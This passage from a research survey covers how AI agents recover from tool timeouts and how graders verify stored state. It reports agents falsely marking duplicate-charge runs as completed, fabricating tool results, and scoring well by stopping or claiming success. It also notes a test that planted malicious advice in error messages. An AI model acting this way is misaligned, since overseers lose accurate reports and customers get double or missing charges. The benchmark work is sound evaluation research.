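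LIMBO's services are simulated and its faults are injected, so its rates don't show how often agents would charge customers twice in practice. The runs use only twelve task templates, and those that share a template tend to turn out alike, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 25,930 independent runs. GPT-6 Astra's late-commit rate, for example, is 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 42. Li added several analyses after registering the study's plan, including those on waiting and on keys for every action, and he describes them as exploratory.

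The agents also had an unusual advantage. Every instruction in LIMBO ends with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which few real users would think to write. Li removed that sentence for six models and repeated the same runs:

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence (percent) | Without it (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply, 500 error or partial batch | 12 | 22 |
| Late commit | 58 | 71 |
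| Double delivery | 74 | 75 |

Most of the change in the first row came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29 to 51 percent. The frontier models' rate rose from 4 to 7 percent. Double deliveries hardly changed, as expected, since the agent can't see this fault. Without the sentence, agents still completed the task in every run where the service hadn't executed the first request, so the extra caution doesn't explain their successes in those runs.

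The wording of the tool descriptions had a similar effect. When Li deleted every statement about read delays, the duplicate rate in matched runs rose from 22 to 34 percent, but explicitly warning that an action was unsafe to repeat did not help. Evaluators who copy LIMBO's design should therefore run each task with and without the request for exactly-once action, and use the tool descriptions the agent will have in deployment.

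## When a retry is justified

Suppose two agents each receive a timeout on the 40-dollar charge. The first sends the charge again at once, without an idempotency key. The network happened to lose its original request, so the ledger shows one charge. The second repeats the call with its original key, and its ledger also shows one charge. Both runs count as exactly-once successes, but the first agent would have charged the customer twice if the network had lost only the reply. An evaluator has to score the decision as well as its result to predict how the agents will handle the next timeout.

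### A rule for retries

Liu and colleagues designed RetryBench to score the decision. Under their rule, a retry is admissible in two cases. In one, the service guarantees that repeating the request with the chosen key will not create a second effect. In the other, the evidence proves that the original attempt ended without an effect and cannot have one later. They write this as

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

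where *a* is the proposed retry with its key, if it has one, *o* is what the agent has observed, and *c* is the tool contract. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of hidden worlds compatible with both. Terminal(*w*) means that the original attempt is over in world *w*, and EffectFree(*w*) means that it changed nothing. The symbols ∨, ∀ and ∧ stand for "or", "for every" and "and".

The set of worlds consistent with the evidence must not be empty. Contradictory evidence makes it empty, and any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so any retry would count as justified. If a billing service reports that it never received a charge but also returns a charge number for it, the agent must treat this as an inconsistency, not as permission to retry.

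On the invoice task, a timeout followed by an empty list of charges doesn't satisfy the rule, because the request may still be in a queue. A status lookup showing that the original request has permanently failed does, as does a refusal such as "too many requests" if the service guarantees that it never executes a refused request.

Whether a key protects a retry depends on how the service enforces it. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) describes a simulated service that checks keys only when a request arrives and doesn't reserve them for requests in progress. A delayed charge passes the check and waits. When the agent repeats the call with the same key, the service finds no completed charge under that key and charges the card. The original charge then goes through without a second check, and the customer pays 80 dollars. Retinraj took six recorded runs in which an agent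 had repeated a request after a lookup showed it as pending. When replayed against this service without further safeguards, all six produced a duplicate.

The rule is also strict because it ignores how likely and how harmful each outcome is. Let *p* be the probability that the original charge has gone through or still will, *D* the harm from a duplicate charge and *M* the harm from a missing one. An unprotected retry does *pD* of harm on average and stopping does (1 − *p*)*M*, so retrying does less harm when *p* < *M*/(*M* + *D*). If a double charge is nine times as bad as an unpaid invoice, a retry is justified when *p* is below 10 percent, although the rule forbids it. For a duplicate line in a log file, the threshold would be much higher. The strict rule is easier to defend for payments, since an agent seldom has a reliable estimate of *p*.

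### Counting charges in each hidden world

RetryBench gives the agent one decision after a timeout, then plays out that decision in every hidden world that fits the evidence. Typically, the agent has a lookup that found nothing but may be out of date. The original request may have failed for good, it may still be in progress, or it may have gone through without showing up yet. If the list of charges on the invoice task could lag in this way, the customer would end up with the following number of charges:

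| Agent's action | Request failed for good | Request still in progress | Charge exists but is not visible yet | Is the retry justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Repeat with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Wait, or report the charge as unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 | No retry |
| Stop and report the charge as complete | 0 | 1 | 1 | No retry |

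Repeating the request with the original key is the only option that results in one charge in every possible case. Waiting has the same effect as giving up here, because the agent gets no further observations.

If a grader counts only duplicates, an agent that takes no further action gets a perfect score, even when a valid key would have let it finish safely. If a grader counts only good end states, that agent is right in two of the three cases, and one that repeats the charge with a new key is right in one. Both agents' scores then depend on which faults the evaluator included, because a test with mostly lost requests would favour careless retries and one with mostly lost replies would favour doing nothing.

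Liu and colleagues therefore report separately whether a retry was justified, how many effects resulted and whether the agent completed its recovery. Their measure of completed recovery requires exactly one effect and a decision to treat the task as complete, but not that the agent had grounds for that decision. An agent that always stopped and claimed success would meet this standard in two of the three worlds, so evaluators should score the claim separately.

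### How the description of a key changed decisions

The first RetryBench study tested whether models would reuse a valid key when the prompt also showed an invalid one. The four tasks were to start an automated build, open an issue, publish a release and post a review comment. The prompt gave the original key and explained that the service would merge repeated requests that used it, that a different key would not prevent duplicates, and that an empty lookup proved nothing. Retrying with the original key was therefore always correct.

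GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra made that choice in all 40 decisions under each of four versions of the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna's choices depended on how the prompt described the invalid key:

| Description of the invalid key | Reused the valid key | Used the invalid key | Left it unresolved | Replays with a duplicate | Replays with exactly one effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
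| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 79 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 119 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 102 |

Each decision has three replays, one for each hidden world. An agent that left everything unresolved would end up with exactly one effect in 80 of 120 replays, one more than Luna achieved with the "Candidate recovery key". The duplicate count doesn't show how often Luna completed the task safely. It is zero for both "Alternative" and "Unrelated", although Luna completed the task safely 39 times with one wording and only 22 times with the other.

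Liu and colleagues then tried three new phrasings of each kind of description. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key some sort of "recovery key", 113 of 120 when the description was neutral, and 93 of 120 when it said the invalid key was unrelated. Results varied even among the "unrelated" phrasings. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions with "not suggested for use" and 25 of 40 with "not an endorsement".

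The descriptions differed in more than format, because the word "recovery" may have seemed like a recommendation. But the prompt stated that a different key gave no protection, and all of Luna's unjustified retries used the displayed invalid key. An evaluator who tested only one description could have concluded that Luna handles keys almost perfectly or that it can't be trusted with them, depending on which one they tested.

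The second study offered no key, so no retry met the rule. The models had to choose between retrying, stopping, waiting and leaving the matter unresolved, and Liu and colleagues listed these options in all 24 orders. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. For example, when the prompt labelled the evidence as weak, GPT-5.4 retried in 56 percent of cases with "retry" first and 78 percent otherwise. The drop came mainly from two of the four tasks. These prompts didn't explain that a lookup could be out of date, so Liu and colleagues don't count the retries as errors. Evaluators who offer a fixed list of actions should still vary its order.

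Both studies cover only four invented software tasks and a few phrasings, with the models' reasoning switched off and one decision per episode. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left all 128 decisions unresolved. But in LIMBO, where a run could include up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated the action in most late commits. The tasks and settings differ, but a model that holds back at one decision may still act on a later turn.

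### The same timeout with and without a hidden effect

*Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) tested five models as agents on pairs of runs, using 81 software-engineering templates. Both runs in a pair returned the same timeout message, but the service had executed the action in only one of them. According to Li, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status lookup or a stable key. Sun did not test delayed reads or partial execution. RetryBench extends the design with stale lookups and requests still in progress.

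An agent that always retries, or never does, fails on one run of each pair. Retinraj's results show why a benchmark needs both kinds of run. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to recover from timeouts while sending an invoice, opening a ticket or charging a payment. When the service had already executed the action or was still working on it, all 1,152 runs ended with exactly one effect. When it had not executed the action, only 39 of 576 runs did, and in all the others the action never happened. The agents could have earned the perfect score on the first group by doing nothing. (Half of all the runs also contained malicious advice in the error message, which the agents did not follow.)

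The main cause seems to have been the phrase "exactly one". In new runs where the service had not executed the action, Retinraj added a sentence explaining that the phrase referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, and successful recoveries rose from 10 to 276 of 288. LIMBO's agents nearly always finished the task in such cases despite a similar instruction, so the phrase doesn't always have this effect. It is worth checking whether a clearer instruction solves the problem before concluding that an agent is too cautious.

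### Checking before repeating

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested software that checks the state of the service before any retry. After an ambiguous response, the software pauses and runs a read-only check that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". If the result is "true", the effect is there and the software reports success. If it is "false", the software repeats the call once with the same key. If it is "unknown", the software doesn't repeat the call.

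The experiment tested one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks, each at three fault levels. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The probability of a timeout was 5, 20 or 35 percent, and other faults became more common as it rose. Each method had 25 runs per setting, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task | Fault level | Success, retry only (percent) | Success, with check (percent) | Duplicates, retry only (percent) | Duplicates, with check (percent) |
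|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84 | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| Activate customer | High | 64 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| Record invoice | Low | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
| Record invoice | High | 96 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

Duplicates fell in all six settings, and the reduction was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in four. However, the retry-only agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when deciding for itself. A run can also count as a success despite duplicates. At the high fault level, the agent with the check succeeded in every run of the customer task but repeated an action in a fifth of them.

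In a separate experiment on the customer task, retrying without a check produced about 58 percent success and 42 percent duplicates. Checking first and retrying only if necessary produced 72 percent success and 28 percent duplicates. Checking without ever retrying did slightly better, with 80 percent success and 20 percent duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that a retry can fix a real failure but also creates another chance for something to go wrong. The choice of faults probably matters too, because every timeout occurs after the service has started or finished the action. The test includes no case where the request never arrived and only a retry could complete the task.

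A "false" result from the check doesn't by itself justify a retry under RetryBench's rule, because the original request may still be in progress. Li tested similar software in LIMBO's runs with a 90-second delay. The software waited only for any documented read delay before checking, and agents duplicated the action in 62 percent of runs with it and 61 percent without it. Mansoor and colleagues' software also sends a key, which can justify the retry if the service honours it.

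### Separating recovery from ability

An agent may fail after a fault because it couldn't have done the task anyway. To account for this, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, pair every faulty run with a clean run that starts from the same conditions. For pair *i*, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the clean run succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let *F*ᵢ be the same for the faulty run. The *conditional recovery rate* is

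Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ,

which is the share of tasks the agent could do normally that it also completed despite the fault.

In the main study, two small Llama models worked on 12 business workflows in which the service executed an action but the reply was lost. They succeeded in 83.5 percent of clean runs, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.7 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 79.2 percent of clean runs. With software that simply repeated failed calls, their conditional recovery rate was 21.5 percent when the fault came after the service had executed the action and 78.4 percent when it came before.

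These figures reflect the software and the services more than the models' judgement. The software repeated calls up to three times after any error. In the main study, this produced duplicates in 53.3 percent of runs, including every run of five workflows whose services had no protection against repeats. When Sah and colleagues added keys to all 12 workflows for Gemini and GLM-5.2, the conditional recovery rate rose to 97.2 percent, with no duplicates.

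Sah and colleagues also report an unsafe-retry rate, but in this study they call a retry unsafe only if it creates a duplicate, so the rate is identical to the duplicate rate. If an agent blindly repeats a database change and the database rejects the second copy, the retry doesn't count as unsafe. RetryBench, by contrast, can mark a retry as unjustified even when it creates no duplicate.

UndoBench can also give too much credit for inaction. One recovery method checked the service before retrying and did not retry if it couldn't tell what had happened. In seven workflows it had no way to check, so it never retried, and it scored 100 percent. Not retrying was correct because the service had always executed the action in that test. If the request had been lost, not retrying would have left the customer uncharged.

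### Giving credit for caution

Waiting, asking a person and reporting uncertainty all avoid duplicates, so the grader needs to know whether the agent had a safe way to finish. Caution deserves credit if no available retry satisfies the rule and no available query could change that. For a timed-out charge, the right response depends on what the agent has to work with:

| What the agent has | Response that earns credit | Response that earns none |
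|---|---|---|
| A valid key | Repeat with the same key | Ask a person or give up |
| A lookup that also shows pending requests | Check the status, then finish the task | Give up without checking |
| A known limit on delays | Wait for the limit and any read delay, check, then finish | Wait and never return to the task |
| A person who can see pending requests | Ask, then act on the answer | Repeat because the list is empty |
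| None of these | Report the charge as unresolved | Repeat the charge or claim success |

A test with only one decision can't show whether waiting was useful, because it ends before the agent can check again. The evaluator needs a simulated clock and enough turns for the agent to finish. Time taken should be scored separately, so that an agent that waits an hour before every retry doesn't look as good as one that uses an idempotency key.

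The evaluator can score requests for help by considering both the agent's behaviour and the tool contract. Li's grading program classifies what each agent does after a fault: asking the operator, stopping without a check, checking before a retry, or retrying with the same or a new key. Asking the operator about a charge with a valid key is unnecessary, but asking about an email that the agent can't verify may be the only safe way to finish. If the operator always answers correctly and the agent can ask without penalty, it can score well by asking about everything, so the evaluator should count unnecessary requests.

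Reports of uncertainty need a similar check. The evaluator can use the agent's observations to identify the unresolved requests, then compare them with the ones the agent listed as uncertain. One score is the share of unresolved requests that the agent listed, and another is the share of listed requests that were unresolved. An agent that lists every request as uncertain gets a perfect score on the first measure but does poorly on the second.

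This comparison has to use what the agent had observed, not the ledger. If a request without a key times out and the list of charges is then empty, "I could not confirm the charge" is the right report even if the ledger later shows exactly one charge. Li's measure of overclaiming instead counts a report of "completed" only if the task failed or a duplicate remains, so it does not penalise an agent that guesses correctly.

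The distinction between a justified action and a lucky one also applies when the agent isn't retrying. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes tests in which a lookup fails and the agent later changes a record that depends on it. The change counts as supported only if the necessary information came from a successful tool result or an authorised statement by the user. In simulated airline tasks, agents sometimes completed the task but made unsupported changes. On the invoice task, an agent that couldn't read the invoice might charge 40 dollars because the customer's previous invoices were for that amount. The ledger would be correct, but the agent would have no justification for the charge.

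## What a text reply or a screenshot can and cannot show

Some agents work through ordinary graphical programs instead of dedicated tools. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a mouse click or some typing, and the next screenshot serves as the tool result. If such a *computer-use agent* carries out the invoice task on the billing service's website, the evaluator gets a closing message, "I have charged the customer 40 dollars", and a last screenshot in which the invoice has a green "Paid" label. Both could look exactly the same if the billing table contained no charge. According to *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), many systems for training and testing computer-use agents nevertheless determine success mainly from screenshots.

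### When a change persists

A change *persists* if a later, independent reader of the system finds the intended state. The reader could be a program that queries the database or a colleague who opens the customer's account the next morning.

- *Later* means after the agent has finished and after any known delay in the system. If the sent folder lags by two minutes, a search after one minute is too early.
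- *Independent* means that the reader doesn't rely on the agent's report, or on the browser window or program that the agent used. That window may contain changes that exist nowhere else.
- *The intended state* means the right value in the right record. A charge of 400 dollars may stay in the billing table forever, but it isn't the change that the user wanted.

Some awkward cases are clear under this definition. If the agent writes the receipt and leaves it in the drafts folder, the draft persists, but a reader won't find a sent receipt. If the billing service accepts a charge and cancels it an hour later, a reader will find the charge after ten minutes but not the next day, so the evaluator has to specify when the reader looks. If the agent refunds a duplicate charge, the intended state persists, but the run still isn't an exactly-once success.

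A screenshot can also show the correct selections before they have taken effect. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,910 short tasks with parts of web pages such as date pickers, sliders and tables. A choice counts only once it has taken effect, which for some tasks means pressing Apply, Save, OK or Confirm. In one task, the page contains three similar tables named Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and press that table's own Apply button, leaving the other two tables unfiltered. An agent that selects both filters but does not press Apply fails.

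Guan and colleagues call the result a *committed end state*. Their checking program reads it from the page in the browser, so a choice can count as committed even if reloading the page would erase it. This doesn't matter for a filter, which only changes what the user sees, but it would matter for a change to a customer's email address, because the evaluator needs to know that the server has the new one.

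An evaluation can also hide an agent's failure to save its work. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. After the agent stops, the harness tries to save the open work in applications where saving matters. This is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can edit a document, but an agent that forgets to save may get the same score as one that remembers. An evaluator who wants to test whether agents save their work should leave everything as the agent left it.

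### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on replies and screenshots has four premises:

1. The task asks for a stored state, such as one row in the billing table.
2. A reply is text that the model generated. The harness delivers it to the user whatever the billing table contains.
3. A screenshot is a picture of what one program displayed at one moment. The program may be displaying values from its own memory, and it displays only part of what the system stores.
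4. The same reply or the same picture can therefore occur with different stored states, including some that satisfy the task and some that do not.

It follows that neither a reply nor a screenshot can prove by itself that the intended state is stored.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the point about screenshots mathematically. Let *s* be the full state of the computer and *f*(*s*) the picture it produces. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 looks the same whether it contains that number or a formula that adds up the column, so two different states can have *f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂). Let *G*(*s*) be 1 if the state satisfies the task and 0 if it does not. If the task was to enter a formula, *G*(*s*₁) and *G*(*s*₂) differ. A judge that receives only the picture can't tell the two states apart, however accurately it reads the picture. This is Li's observation equivalence,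 but here it is the grader that can't distinguish the possibilities.

The argument rules out proof, but a reply or screenshot can still be useful evidence. One way to measure how useful is the *likelihood ratio*,

P(*e* | success) / P(*e* | failure),

where *e* is the evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way and tells the evaluator nothing. In LIMBO, agents marked 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate as "completed". Even if they had marked every run without a duplicate that way too, the ratio would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. An agent's report of completion therefore barely helps an evaluator decide whether the customer paid twice. A screenshot usually does better, as the experiments below show.

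### Errors in both directions

A screenshot can make a failed run look successful or a successful run look failed. On the website of the billing service, it might happen like this:

| What happens | What the screenshot shows | What the service has stored | Verdict from the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page displays "Paid" before the server answers, and the server then rejects the payment | "Paid" | No charge | Wrong pass |
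| The agent types a new address for the receipt but never presses Save | The new address | The old address | Wrong pass |
| The agent charges the card with a separate tool while the invoice page stays open | "Unpaid" | One charge | Wrong fail |
| The agent turns off automatic repeat billing, which no page displays | The same page as before | The new setting | A guess |

Many web pages update their display immediately and send the request to the server in the background, because this feels faster to the user. If the server rejects the request, a well-built page changes the display back, but a screenshot taken before then can show, for example, a payment as complete when it never went through.

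Shi and colleagues' test runs include real examples of the other three. In one, an agent had to copy a column of customer numbers in a spreadsheet and pad them with zeros to seven digits. It did so correctly from the command line, but the open spreadsheet window didn't refresh. A judge that saw only the screenshots scored the run 0 out of 1, while a judge that opened the file found all the right values.

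In another, the user asked the agent to mirror an image. The agent flipped it in the image editor GIMP, but the run ended with a save dialog still open. The flipped image existed in the program's memory, but the file was unchanged. This judge could inspect the program and found the flip in the editor's undo history. It passed the run, reasoning that the user hadn't asked for the image to be saved. Shi and colleagues count the pass as an error, because someone who asks for an edit normally expects to keep it.

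The hidden setting made Chrome open an unwanted website whenever it started. Chrome's general settings page looked the same before and after the agent's work, and the judge that saw only screenshots gave a score of 0.10. But the agent had succeeded, because the stored preferences no longer contained the website's address.

The pictures in these examples lacked the decisive fact, but in other cases a picture shows it as a tiny detail. Wei and colleagues describe a spreadsheet task in which the agent should have entered "alpha" and "beta" in two neighbouring cells but typed "alpha beta" into one. The result looks almost right if the grid lines are thin or the image is reduced. A program that reads the workbook can check which cell contains what. A sharper picture or a better vision model could also help here, but neither would show whether GIMP had saved the file.

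### What a reply establishes

A reply is good evidence of what the agent told the user, which is sometimes what the evaluator needs to know, but it is much weaker evidence of what happened. *ToolFailBench* (July 2026) tests 19 models on 1,000 tasks for failures that include ignoring a tool's result and fabricating one. On the invoice task, an agent would be ignoring a result if it reported a payment after the service declined the card, and fabricating one if it quoted a charge number that no tool had returned. The best model's clean tool-use rate was 86.33 percent.

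A grader can catch both failures by comparing the reply with the tool results in the transcript. But this comparison only shows whether the agent accurately reported what it received. The transcript doesn't show a double delivery, so to detect one, the grader also has to compare the reply with the stored state.

CRAB-Bench also checks that the booking an agent states matches the stored one. This check is useful even when the stored booking is correct. Suppose the agent charges the customer 40 dollars but tells the user that it charged 400. The billing table is right, but the user may refund 360 dollars that nobody paid. A grader that checks only the table would miss this mistake, so the reply needs a separate score.

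A specific reply is also easier to check than a vague one, such as "all done". If the reply is "I created charge 7731 for invoice 1042", a program can look up both numbers. The charge number adds little evidence until someone looks it up, because a model can invent a plausible number as easily as it can falsely claim success.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an automatic judge, a language model with tools for inspecting the screen, files, databases and settings that an agent leaves behind. The judge can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but it doesn't accept the message alone as proof that a requirement was met. In one run, the user asked for a single video and the agent reported success, but the phone's media store contained three new clips. A judge that saw the final screenshot passed the run, and so did a checking program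 that a model had written for the task. Across the three test environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80 percent of such false reports, a higher share than either alternative rejected in any of them.

### Judging from images compared with checking the state

Three studies have measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it can't inspect the stored state. Shi and colleagues collected 321 runs of computer-use agents on an Ubuntu desktop. By their classification, a judge could typically assess only 40 of the tasks from the visible interface. Another 192 required inspecting an output file, and 89 depended on hidden settings. They tested three models as judges in two setups, one with the first and last screenshots and the other with the screenshots plus tools for examining the computer. In the second setup, the judge first lists the conditions for success and then looks for evidence of each.

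Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that received the task and the final screenshot and had to answer in one word. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. The runs came from the benchmarks AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (tasks in scientific software).

Wei and colleagues had people grade 120 runs, then compared the human verdicts with those of a language-model judge and their own checking programs. The judge read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then looked at the screenshots from the steps it chose as relevant.

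| Test | Accuracy without access to the state (percent) | Accuracy with access (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| Same runs, GPT-5.4 | 76.3 | 85.4 |
| Same runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.8 | 85.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, AndroidWorld | 78.4 | 90.5 |
| Same judges, OSWorld | 73.4 | 79.5 |
| Same judges, ScienceBoard | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Wei and colleagues, 120 desktop runs | 79.2 | 94.2 |

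Judges with access to the state were more accurate in every comparison, by 6 to 15 points. Part of that difference comes from their more elaborate procedure and the extra work they did. With GPT-5.5, for example, the judge that saw only screenshots used about 3,000 tokens per run, while the one with tools used a median of 14,900 and a mean of 59,500.

To separate the two, Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA's full procedure on AndroidWorld twice, once with access to the screen only and once with file and database queries as well. Accuracy was 77.0 percent with the screen alone and 90.5 percent with both. VeriCUA may decline to give a verdict, which these figures count as "failed". It reached a verdict in 45 percent of the runs with the screen alone and 82 percent with both. The stored data let the judge settle cases it had left open, and a file or database query supported every additional correct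 verdict. The data did not make this judge any better at catching false successes, since it wrongly passed three failed runs either way.

The studies differ on which error a judge without access is likely to make. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the most accurate of four existing image judges wrongly failed 59 of 171 successful runs and wrongly passed only 9 of 150 failed ones. Sun and colleagues' one-word judge passed between 15 and 28 percent of failed runs, depending on the environment. One likely reason is how each judge handled missing evidence. Shi and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the judge's score was above 0.8, so an uncertain score effectively counted as a failure. In one case, the user wanted the media player VLC to hide its controls permanently. The screenshot showed the controls hidden but couldn't show whether VLC had saved the setting. The judge gave the run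 a cautious 0.75, so it was wrongly counted as a failure.

An evaluator should report how often a judge fails good runs and how often it passes bad ones, because the two errors have different effects. Failing good runs understates what an agent can do and penalises it in training for correct work, while a judge that passes bad runs may approve an agent that leaves invoices uncharged.

Two of the studies, by Shi and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, took the correct answers from each task's own checking program, which inspects the stored state. This favours judges that inspect the same state, and when the program is wrong, a judge that correctly disagrees with it is marked wrong. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of the 28 OSWorld runs counted as VeriCUA's false passes were successes that the official program had marked as failures. The comparison by Wei and colleagues avoids this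 problem because people supplied the answers, and it shows the largest gap in the table.

### Access alone does not make a judge right

A judge with full access can still fail to use it. In one of Shi and colleagues' runs, the user asked for VLC to fill the whole screen. The agent did this, but the playback controls briefly appeared over the video. The judge, running on GPT-5.5, took the controls as a sign that the video was still in a window and marked the run as a failure. It could have compared the window's size with the screen's, as the benchmark's own program did, but it relied only on the screenshot.

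In another run, a user wanted Chrome to warn them about unsafe websites. The judge checked the browser's stored preferences and security page, found standard protection switched on, and passed the run, but the benchmark required enhanced protection. The user's request didn't name a level, so the benchmark was arguably as much at fault as the judge. More access would not have settled the disagreement, because it concerned what the user meant.

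A judge can also change the state it is examining. Shi and colleagues replayed the same recorded actions for every judge and ran the checking program afterwards. The program counted 171 successes after the image judges and 152 after the GPT-5.5 judge with tools. The possible causes they mention include delays in the applications and the judge's own clicks and commands. VeriCUA prevents the judge from causing such changes by restricting it to read-only queries.

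The clearest demonstration comes from StateAct, an agent system that checks its own work. Its main agent writes code to work on files and application data directly, and hands the few purely visual steps to a second agent. When the main agent reports that it has finished, a separate *finish check* examines the computer. The model that runs this check receives the user's instruction but none of the agent's messages, so the agent's account can't influence the result. If the work fails the check, the agent has up to three attempts to fix the problem.

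Yang and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. In one example of a failure the check can catch, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar, but the calendar's own store contained only eight. The agent's copy in the downloads folder was complete, so a reader who relied on it would have found nothing wrong.

Overall, though, the check passed most of the imperfect work. These are its final verdicts for the 105 tasks that reached it:

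| Result according to the benchmark | Check passed it | Check rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28 | 1 |
| Not fully correct | 68 | 8 |

Fully correct tasks passed the check 97 percent of the time and imperfect ones 89 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, no better than that of the completion reports in LIMBO. Yang and colleagues explain that the check detects missing, unsaved or misplaced results but has no independent source for the correct values. If the agent has misread the instruction, the model performing the check tends to misread it the same way. By their count, a check of this kind could have caught only 14 of the 68.

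The finish check still helped. Removing it lowered the share of fully correct tasks from 26.9 to 23.1 percent, presumably because the agent could no longer repair the problems the check had found. But the check would be a poor way to grade the agent's work. An evaluator can judge the result better, because whoever designs the invoice task knows that the amount should be 40 dollars and can look for it.

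### When the screen or the reply is the better evidence

The argument's first premise, that the task requires a stored state, is false for some tasks. If the user asks how much the customer paid last month, the agent only has to produce an answer, and a grader should compare it with the correct figure. If the user asks for a poster with the title in the centre, someone has to look at the poster. Yang and colleagues accept that stored data gives no advantage in grading image editing, page layout or the appearance of a chart. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one requirement that their programs couldn't check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. They left these tasks out of the benchmark, so its results provide little evidence about work of this kind.

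Many tasks need both kinds of check. If an agent has to send a readable receipt, for example, a grader can query the sent folder to confirm that the receipt is there and use a screenshot to check that it is readable.

An evaluator may also have no access to the stored state. If an agent books a hotel on a live website, the hotel company won't open its database to graders. Sun and colleagues measured what a judge can do with recordings alone, using WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. With screenshots, VeriCUA's investigation settled 33 percent of the runs. It settled 75 percent when the recording also included the browser's accessibility tree, a structured text description of the page intended for screen readers. Overall accuracy stayed at 80.0 percent because VeriCUA used a quick first judgement for the runs it couldn't settle. The tree can include text and links that a screenshot leaves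 out, but it still describes the page and not the server's database.

Even on a live site, the evaluator can usually check the result independently after the agent has finished, by opening a new browser, logging in and looking up the booking. This page comes from the server rather than the agent's window, so it won't show unsaved edits or a "Paid" label that appeared too early. The evaluator still sees only what the site shows its customers.

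It is also true that vision models are improving. Sun and colleagues tried several models as judges of 1,019 recorded runs that people had labelled, including a hard subset of 284. Each model gave its verdict in a single step, while VeriCUA investigated the recording over many steps:

| Judge | Accuracy on the hard subset (percent) | Accuracy on all recordings (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0 | 87.0 |
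| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4 | 87.2 |

A stronger model made up nearly all of the difference on the hard subset and overtook VeriCUA on the full set. Even stronger models are now available, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that image judges still make as many mistakes as in the older comparisons. But nobody could inspect the stored state in this test, so it measures only how well models interpret a recording. Better models will notice that "alpha beta" is in one cell, but they can't read a setting that isn't in the picture. On the live AndroidWorld runs, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the final-screenshot judge's accuracy by just 1.3 points, to 79.7 percent, while VeriCUA had reached 90.5 percent with the weaker model.

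Checks of the stored state also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the verdicts of their checking programs with those of a language-model judge. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checking program was wrong on 76 of these. In one, the agent had correctly tagged three photographs, but the program looked for the tags in the wrong database file and marked four of the ten requirements as failed. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 errors. On 120 runs that people had graded, the programs' agreement with the human verdicts rose from 85.2 to 94.1 percent after such repairs. Before the repairs, their agreement was only about six points higher than the language-model judge's, so a hastily written state check may have little advantage over a good judge with screenshots.

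A state check can also pass a run that leaves the user with a problem. For example, the billing table might contain the one correct charge while the customer's page still shows "Unpaid", so the customer may well pay again. If the task includes what a person should see, the evaluator has to check the display as well as the table.

### Combining weak evidence

Each kind of evidence answers a different question about the charge:

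| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply | What the agent told the user | Whether the charge exists |
| A success message from the tool | What the service answered | Whether the service charged the card more than once |
| A screenshot from the agent's window | What that program displayed at that moment | Whether the server has the same data |
| The same page in a new session | What the server shows a later reader | Data that no page displays |
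| A query of the billing table | Which charges stand when the query runs | Charges that the agent has refunded, and what the customer sees |
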